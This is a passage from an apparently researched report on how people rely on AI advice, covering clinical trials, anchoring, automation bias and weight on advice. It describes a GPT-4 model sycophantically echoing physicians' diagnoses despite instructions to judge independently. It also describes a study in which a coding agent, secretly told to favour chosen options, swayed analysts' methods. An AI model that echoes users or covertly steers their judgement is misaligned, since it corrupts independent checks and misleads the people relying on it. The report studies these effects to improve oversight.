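Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. They also report a median of 89.5%, so 90% is probably the median and 87% the mean. Either way, both groups of aided physicians clearly scored higher than unaided physicians, and neither group's scores were clearly different from those of the model alone. The model mostly helped by preventing very low scores.

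Physicians who saw the model's view first scored 3 points higher overall than those who went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for physician first to an 8-point advantage for model first, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the model's view first scored 8.9% higher, and this difference is probably not due to chance. When physicians went first, their score on those answers rose after they saw the model's view in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

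The design's contribution to the gain is less certain, because nobody in this trial used an ordinary chatbot and the comparison has to be with the physicians in the 2023 trial. Unaided physicians scored almost the same in both trials, as did the model alone, which supports the researchers' view that the design made the difference. But the newer participants had more practice with generative AI, since 9% had never used it, compared with 16% in 2023. Their unaided score also comes from first answers, given before they looked at each case again with the model's help, and a second look might have improved some answers without any AI.

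### When the second opinion repeats the first

A second opinion is worth having because the first hasn't influenced it. The standing prompt in Everett and colleagues' trial told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the message already contained those answers.

After the trial, the researchers checked whether the instruction had worked. In 29 cases from each group, they compared the model's diagnoses with the three that a physician had written down before using the system. All three appeared in the model's own list of five in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's list, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample is small and covers only two patients, but the increase in shared diagnoses is too large to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency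 of language models to agree with their users, which they trace partly to training that rewards answers people like.

A doctor in this position can't tell whether the model reached the same answer independently or repeated theirs. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on some yes-or-no question, a model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.03), or about 96%. If the model instead repeats the doctor's answer half the time, that chance falls to about 87%. Nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study said that the model's suggestions had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

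Advice that repeats the doctor's own judgement also hides errors. In the invented clinic of the previous section, the doctor and the model disagreed about 133 patients, and the doctor was wrong about 78 of them. If the model had adopted the doctor's answer in half of the disagreements, about 39 of those errors would have gone unnoticed.

The remedy is to run the model on the case in a separate session, without the doctor's answer, and then compare the two answers. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer is not enough. An organisation testing a system it has bought should first submit the same case a few times with no answer attached, to see how much the output varies, because the GPT-4 model in this trial gave different lists for the same patient from one session to the next. It can then submit the case several times with different answers attached, including a wrong one, and check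 whether the model's "independent" view changes by more than that. Newer models may copy more or less than this one did, so the test is worth repeating with each version.

### Who should answer first

People drift towards an answer they have already seen, as the model did. Psychologists call this anchoring. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. An official sees the rating first, then clicks one button to confirm it or another to change it. Officials changed it 3.2% of the time, though only 18% of the people it had rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The rating can still be useful if other prisoners reoffend much less often, but an official who never has to form a view is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

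Agudo and colleagues simulated this arrangement with members of the public, who judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read sets of seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and a supposed AI system gave them incorrect support. Some saw its assessment before making their own judgement and others afterwards. Across the experiments, incorrect support made people less accurate, particularly when it came first.

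Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had found something similar in 2021, in an experiment that Agudo and colleagues summarise. Participants had to identify which ingredient in a dish contained the most carbohydrate, so that they could replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who had to answer before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less than people who saw the suggestion first. The researchers called answering first a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that makes people think analytically before they can take a shortcut. It didn't remove automation bias altogether.

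Forcing people to answer before they see advice can also make them accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*). Suppose a person and a model disagree 30 times and the model is right in 20 of those cases. If answering first makes people reject an extra fifth of the model's advice, they miss four good corrections and avoid two bad ones. Answering first helps overall only if the model is usually wrong when the two disagree, or if its errors do much more harm than the person's.

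This may be why the experiments' results seem to conflict. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment used an AI that misled people, so anchoring on it could only do harm. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model scored higher than the physicians, and physicians who saw its assessment first did at least as well as those who first made their own. An organisation can safely show people an AI's advice first, provided it knows the AI is a good adviser.

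To keep checking, a clinic could show doctors the model's answer first in most cases, but require them to give their own answer before seeing it in a randomly chosen tenth.

### One recommendation, several options, or a warning

Many designers have hoped to reduce blind acceptance by making advice less prescriptive. If doctors see several reasonable treatments, or only the ones to avoid, they have to choose for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this idea in the sepsis experiment described at the start of the report. Each of the 228 critical-care physicians saw one form of advice and decided one randomly chosen case without any. They had checked the system against the records of 6,928 past patients. Its recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, and the experiment used only complex cases.

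| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

Only the difference between giving physicians one recommendation and giving them options to avoid is too large to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any form of advice beat no advice, although the evidence for a single recommendation came close. It does show that physicians given one recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone.

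The researchers represented each treatment as a square on a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the use of vasopressors on the other. They sorted physicians' choices into the recommended treatment, treatments one step away from it on the grid, and all others. A recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. The rise was about the same for good and poor advice, so on this measure the physicians could not tell them apart.

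When the advice was good, the share of physicians choosing a plan one step away from the recommended one fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise alone might be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is not. In the cases with poor advice, plans one step away were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further off. Physicians tended to keep the fluid part of a recommendation and adjust the vasopressor part. Sometimes they chose a plan the system could not have suggested, such as a small amount of fluid followed by a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

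Sivaraman and colleagues think a recommendation that clashed with a physician's own view made the physician reassess the patient, and that a single suggestion left enough attention to do so. Several physicians who saw options to consider found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians in this group chose a listed treatment much more often than unaided physicians did (38.5% against 15.6%), whether the list was good or bad. Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do. When good treatments were wrongly listed as ones to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

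The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after they had collected the data, and they judged the results by expert opinion rather than survival. But the idea that doctors use advice as input to their own reasoning has other support. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 25 physicians thought aloud about sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information. The information helped them with particular steps, such as resolving contradictory signs or considering an alternative, and they valued it when it fitted the step they were on.

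The participants were also unusually well placed to improve on bad advice, since 92% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Junior doctors may not know which parts of a recommendation to keep. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, one surgical trainee said they might be afraid to go against an AI because they would assume it had learned from the best standards.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested whether doctors need a recommendation or only a clear summary of the facts. Their 35 clinicians decided, against a countdown clock, whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the findings, as a colleague would in an emergency room. In some cases a screen also collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and in others it did this and then gave a recommendation once the report had finished. The odds of a correct decision were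 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no help, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone had no clear effect, but it was not clearly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't settle which display is better.

In about a third of cases, the recommendation came too late to matter because the clinician had already answered and moved on. Clinicians who had chosen a wrong answer switched after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of 66 cases, while those who had chosen the right answer switched after seeing a wrong one in 2 of 31. It is reassuring that they followed wrong advice less often than correct advice, but they still kept more than three-quarters of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice.

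Luck appears to have inflated the benefit. The two screens were identical until the recommendation appeared, yet the answers clinicians settled on before then were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% when it was not. These figures exclude clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, which explains some of the gap but probably not all.

### Comments on the person's own plan

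An adviser can also leave the plan to the person and comment on the reasoning. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared this with ordinary recommendations in a simulated investment task. Their 21 participants built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor from 31 funds, each a basket of shares. One version of the assistant suggested funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other asked participants to write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments in their text. It had instructions to point out gaps without recommending particular funds. One participant, who planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, had not thought of buying both until the assistant asked why not, since the funds concentrated on different things.

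Comments and recommendations led to similar portfolios. People spread their money over slightly more countries with comments and improved the balance between industries slightly more with recommendations. The recommendations had more influence, since 45% of trades came straight from them, whereas only 23% of trades made after comments departed from the person's original plan.

The two forms of advice differed more clearly in how people judged their own decisions. After recommendations, 86% felt confident, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. After comments, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who had written out their reasons understood the risks better. That is plausible, but the study had only 21 participants and reports no statistical tests. Eleven people preferred the recommendations and ten preferred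 the comments.

Interviews showed that some participants looked through the critique for sentences that confirmed their plan, and one worried that this would make them overconfident. People whose plans were still rough got the most from the critique, while those who had worked everything out tended to dismiss it as noise. This complicates the case for making people answer before they see advice, because a doctor who has had to write a complete plan may be less willing to change it than one who has jotted down a likely diagnosis and two doubts. If so, the best time for a critique is after someone has formed a view but before they become attached to it.

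### Questions from the model

A model's questions can serve to collect information that will improve its answer or to make the person think. Assistants increasingly use them for the first purpose, to find out what the user prefers before recommending anything. This should help, because people often leave out information the model needs, but it also changes how carefully they read the recommendation.

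Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as renting a flat or choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. The researchers had written the replies in advance and planted a mistake in two out of three, each breaking a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. For example, the lock had to be working within a week. A participant who said they would install it themselves might be recommended a lock that suited self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive.

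| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Replies with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for good and bad replies, so people had not become better at telling them apart. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its replies, although they did not trust it more in general. People accepted 60% of replies with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was on another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel the topic is settled, and that a reply looks carefully considered when it visibly follows their wishes.

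In ordinary use, the questions would also make the replies more accurate, but this experiment fixed the number of mistakes, so it measures only the loss of scrutiny. The participants were not experts and had little at stake. Still, doctors on a ward could lose scrutiny in the same way. For example, a model asks whether the doctor wants to limit fluid because of the patient's heart, the doctor says yes, and the model recommends a diuretic even though the notes show dangerously low blood pressure. Because the advice fits what the doctor has just said, the doctor may not look back at the notes. A sensible precaution is to have the system recheck its advice against the full record after any exchange of questions and show which requirements it has checked.

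Questions meant to make people think have a better record, although the evidence is thinner. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which explanations framed as questions helped people recognise flawed claims. In the report's first sepsis example, the doctor has to look at the patient and give their reasoning to answer which reading over the next hour would change the plan. They could answer "Do you prefer fluids or vasopressors?" by stating only a preference.

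### What each form costs in time

Some forms of advice take time and others save it. The experiments measured time differently, so the figures below mainly show the direction and rough size of each effect.

| Form of advice | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without instructions, diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | No clear change; a median of about 9 minutes per case with or without it |
| Chatbot without instructions, treatment plans (*GPT-4 assistance*) | About 2 minutes more per case |
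| Two opinions compared (Everett and colleagues) | 10.5 minutes per case with the model first, 11.5 with the physician first |
| Summary and recommendation in an emergency (Mastrianni and colleagues) | No measurable change |
| Comments on a written plan (Reicherts and colleagues) | 17.5 minutes, against 8.6 with recommendations |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | Faster reading and checking afterwards, not counting the time spent answering |

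The one-minute difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Without six physicians who did not follow the procedure for going first, it grows to a minute and a half and becomes statistically clear. In the investment task, participants took about 18 minutes when they first built a portfolio without an assistant, so comments on a plan may add little to the time careful thought takes anyway. Writing took up almost half of the 17.5 minutes.

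Two minutes per case adds up to 40 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients, but only six minutes for someone who makes three such decisions. Where there is no time, as in an emergency room, a single recommendation is the most promising form of advice because it takes the least reading and experienced doctors seem able to improve on a poor one. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first. Those people were not experts, and a single recommendation is riskier for novices, who may accept it unchanged.

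Comparing two independent opinions suits decisions where a mistake would be serious and ten minutes are available, such as a difficult diagnosis. This form of advice has the best evidence for raising scores, and if the person goes first, it also records what they thought unaided. Comments on a plan make most sense when there is no single right answer and the person has information the model lacks, as a caseworker planning support for a family might. The only evidence for them is one small study, in which they did not clearly improve the result. They may still be worth the time if the person has to explain the decision to someone else, because the reasons are already written down.

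The form of advice can also affect how much people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more from the AI's explanations alone than with no help, but learned nothing when the AI also gave a recommendation after they had decided. An organisation that trains junior staff might therefore accept slower decisions to help them improve.

All of these experiments used written or simulated cases, whereas a trial in Kenyan clinics, described in the section on live use, involved real patients. Before running a live trial, an organisation can still learn a good deal from old cases with little staff time. Physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 106 seconds per case, so ten staff could each decide 30 cases in about an hour. If each case were randomly assigned one form of advice or none, the organisation would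 have 300 decisions to compare, enough to detect a large difference between forms but not one of a few percentage points.

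## Making trust match the quality of the advice

Whichever form of advice an organisation chooses, the person who receives it still has to decide how far to rely on it. When the advice is a number, the weight on advice measures this reliance. As a formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital planner expects 40 emergency admissions tomorrow, an adviser predicts 60, and the planner settles on 50. The weight on the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. The measure works only if the planner writes down a first estimate before seeing the advice.

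### How far people move, and how far they should

Psychologists were studying how well people's trust matches the quality of human advice long before conversational AI existed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal for the finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards someone else's estimate, though they would usually do better to average the two. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments, including one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people relied more on advisers with a better record. In some cases people adjusted how much they relied on an adviser even when nobody told them the right answers, for instance when the adviser was far less accurate than they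 were.

How far the planner should move depends on how accurate each forecast is. Say the planner's forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 admissions and the adviser's have a typical error of 5. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the planner gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final forecast has this typical error:

√[(1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 5²]

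The error is smallest when the weight on the advice equals the planner's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, which here is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8.

| Weight on advice | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the adviser) | 10.0 |
| 1/3 (the usual habit) | 6.9 |
| 0.5 (splits the difference) | 5.6 |
| 0.8 (best weight) | 4.5 |
| 1 (adopts the advice) | 5.0 |

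A planner who gives their own judgement and the adviser's equal weight does much better than without advice but worse than the adviser alone, so the result is augmentation without synergy. The planner beats the adviser only when the advice gets a weight between 0.6 and 1.

The usual habit of moving a third of the way toward advice does little harm when the adviser is about as accurate as the person advised. If both forecasts had a typical error of 10, this habit would give an error of 7.5, compared with 7.1 for the best weight of 0.5. People who learned to take advice from colleagues of similar ability may therefore have had little reason to change until they got a much more accurate adviser.

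An average weight can also be misleading. If half the planners ignored the advice and the other half adopted it, the average weight would still be 0.5, but the typical error would be 7.9 instead of 5.6. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites research in which people preferred to pick one opinion and rarely beat a simple average.

The calculation changes if the planner and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably will if both work from the same records. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the adviser's forecast in this example rises to 1, so the planner's forecast adds nothing. A less accurate forecast is worth including only if its errors are different enough, and contextual knowledge can make them differ. Any such weight is also best only on average. If the planner knows that a marathon will close half the city's roads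 tomorrow and the adviser doesn't, the planner should move much less than usual toward the adviser's forecast.

An organisation needs a few months of first estimates, advice and outcomes to work out the best weight for its staff to give the advice. Learning that staff give the advice a weight of 0.3 when the best weight is 0.8 is more useful than surveying whether they trust the tool.

### When there is no halfway point

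Some decisions, such as whether to require cash bail or which of two diseases a patient has, don't allow a compromise between a person's first answer and the advice. For these, researchers measure how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and then saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

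| | Adopted CORA's correct answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which a physician gave up a correct answer because a source seemed to support a wrong one. But the same figures imply that the physicians relied on CORA too little overall. In the top row, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases, while the physicians were right in the end in 101. In the bottom row, CORA was right in 50 of 75 and the physicians in 40. Physicians who had adopted every answer CORA gave would have been right about 87% of the time.

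The physicians were also right to take supporting sources seriously. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. However, the researchers did not vary the support at random, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The table therefore can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind.

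Relying too much and relying too little are therefore separate errors, and the same people can make both. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked the output of several AI systems by how much they would rely on it. Over-reliance was similar for a system that let physicians see it using tools (23.9%) and one that only reasoned (27.4%), but distrust of correct answers was 4.6% for the first and 52.9% for the second. The distrust rates are probably too high, because any system that a physician did not rank first counted as distrusted. Still, telling staff to trust the machine more, or less, would at best reduce one error and increase the other.

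### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Two well-known lines of research on how people treat algorithms seem to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, which typically sets in after people see the algorithm err. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people without special expertise gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

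The two results are compatible if people start with high trust in machines and lose it when they see errors. Jones and colleagues found roughly this with language models. Participants' reliance tended to start high and fell only after evidence of mistakes, and a good record did not raise it much further. Participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Trust can also fall in live use. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges used risk scores less over time when sentencing. People may also distrust advice more for some groups than for others. Albright studied a Kentucky bail reform and found that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A court that looks only at its overall override rate would miss this difference.

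Experts can reject good advice too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI system's recommendation, which differed from their own diagnosis in 499 cases. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the recommendation, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors of otology rejected it most often, in 26 cases, or about a third of their disagreements with the system, and were right in 11 of them.

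Automation bias, or relying too much on automated advice, is the opposite failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

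People can make the same mistake as a machine without automation bias, because both find the same cases hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations, but only some physicians saw them. When the model was wrong, 56.9% of the physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis, as did 40.4% of those who did not. The difference could be due to chance. An audit that counted every matching error as automation bias would have put the rate at 57%, but the model's influence was probably closer to 17 percentage points.

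### Analysts and an agent that took sides

Most experiments on reliance use advice that is clearly right or wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested what happens when both options are reasonable. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out causes from data used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

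Along the way, each analyst made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity and whether to count every farm in the cooperative or only those in the programme. For each choice, the researchers (Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin) randomly picked one of the two options for the agent to favour. They told the agent to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been given these instructions.

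The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts split evenly on the rest. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the agent. About half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

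The trial does not show that the analysts chose badly. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* makes the fair point that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their independence. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and they tested one task with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation, perhaps because the recommendation depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid reports that, in one-sided tests, the effect on the overall recommendation was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis (p = 0.069).

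Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the others, and 6 of the 11 made serious errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 had less experience on average, so this comparison is weak evidence of what the agent contributed.

The trial exposes a problem for organisations that treat agreement between staff as a sign of quality. Suppose two analysts would each have split evenly between two methods, and both then use an agent with the same preference. If each follows the agent 86% of the time, they will agree on about 76% of choices instead of 50%. The kind of consistency check described earlier would show an improvement, even though the analysts had only adopted the same model's preference. The researchers suggest having the agent argue for both options, asking for the specialist's view first, and stating clearly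 which decisions must stay with people.

### Admissions officers who barely moved

Lee and colleagues found a very different result in a field experiment at a selective American university. The university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 predicting each applicant's chance of admission, based on its past decisions. Because deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different years, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants.

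Among those applicants, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower score. This gap of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.1 points, or a quarter more admissions, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

Several differences may explain why the analysts followed their agent so often when the officers hardly responded to a score. The officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. The score also came without reasons, whereas the analysts' agent helped with the work and argued for its advice. I suspect the arguments mattered most, but no experiment has varied all these factors at once.

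The officers may have been right to respond only slightly to the score. Adding a year of training data changed most applicants' scores, so the score deserved little weight in individual cases. It also predicted only what the office would usually do. Nobody can calculate the best weight, because admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to wait, as when a doctor orders another test or a social worker calls the school before deciding whether to visit. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether advice makes people less willing to withhold judgement. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

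In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 9.2% of their answers right, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so people with access must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, participants who were not paid for accuracy reported an average of 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

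Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the version that reminded them of this at every question, the incentives raised the share of questions that people with the AI declined from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. These participants also consulted the AI less often. But people without the AI declined 41% of questions under the same incentives. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

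Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that sensible delegation can't explain the effect, because the advice was bad. That seems too strong, since the participants couldn't have known it was bad. Someone whose assistant is usually right about other things has some reason to believe it about films. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when people carry trust over to a subject where the model is weak. A doctor could face this with a rare disease, after months of good advice on common ones. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct.

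An organisation can watch for overconfidence by counting how often staff order further tests, ask a colleague or postpone a decision, before and after it introduces an algorithmic adviser. A fall could mean that the advice resolves doubts, but if accuracy doesn't improve, staff are probably more certain than they should be.

### When outcomes fail to correct trust

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people stop trusting a bad adviser once they see the results. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

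| | Drug works equally for everyone | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

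In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the false labels look true. Treating 89% of one group and 56% of the other would produce recovery rates of about 65% and 48%. A manager who compared recovery rates by label would conclude that the classification worked, although the only difference between the groups was how often they got the drug.

In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. About 5 of the 7 untreated patients also recovered. The 16 successes are easy to remember, but physicians had to compare the two recovery rates to see that the drug did nothing. Only the first experiment measured physicians' general attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither predicted how often they treated patients.

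Vinas and colleagues note that the set-up was artificial. The physicians had no medical history to go on, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated, so deferring to it at first was reasonable. These conditions do less to justify the physicians' ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

Jones and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Students answered difficult questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. Before the final question, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one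 48% of the time.

The students learned directly that the model had been wrong, whereas the physicians learned only that one patient had recovered. A single recovery is almost no evidence of whether a label is correct, and the physicians would have had to keep four running totals to find out. Doctors and judges usually get feedback like the physicians' at best. The remedy is to do the counting for them and regularly give them a table of outcomes for treated and untreated patients under each label. In a real hospital, the treated and untreated groups would differ in other ways, so a statistician would have to adjust for those differences. Where staff never learn the outcomes, they can practise on old cases with known answers, including some where the advice is wrong.

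### Signals of when the advice is reliable

The most common signal is a single figure for overall accuracy, but people can't use it to work out which cases to doubt. Suppose a model is right about 63 of 70 patients without heart disease but only 17 of 30 with it, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A doctor who is right about 70% of patients in each group should follow the model for the first group and decide alone for the second. Together they would be right about 84 of the 100 patients, four more than the model alone.

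In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of signal with 272 online participants, who predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 and learned after each prediction whether they were right. One group worked alone, and four others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. The first of these four saw only the predictions. The second also saw the model's overall accuracy, the third its confidence in each prediction, and the fourth how often it had been right about similar people.

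The researchers report that showing people the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped them tell when to follow it, and that accuracy on similar cases helped slightly more. Their reports conflict on whether stating the model's overall accuracy helps. The 2025 paper concludes that any information about the model's performance improved results compared with none. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers and apparently about the same experiment, concludes that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The conclusions may differ because they used different comparison groups, and the group that worked alone is a weak comparison because the researchers recruited it separately. With only about 50 people in each group, I would treat the ranking of these signals as provisional.

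The later article also reports that the model's accuracy on similar cases was especially useful when the model was confident and wrong. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen half of the model's errors so that both signals would be misleadingly high. Accuracy figures are also unreliable when they come from small groups of past cases. If the model was right about 17 of 30 patients with heart disease, its true accuracy for such patients could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%. In bail decisions, selective labels make accuracy even harder to measure.

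Explanations are a less promising remedy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not clearly change accuracy, but they made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues found much the same in another of their experiments. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence. Although they knew the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time, they closed only a third of the gap between their own accuracy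 and the AI's.

People can also rely on advice differently when their decisions have consequences for them, as the film experiments suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less blindly on automated aids. But ten-cent payments are a poor guide to what a doctor would do, particularly if the law makes it safer to follow the machine, which the next section discusses.

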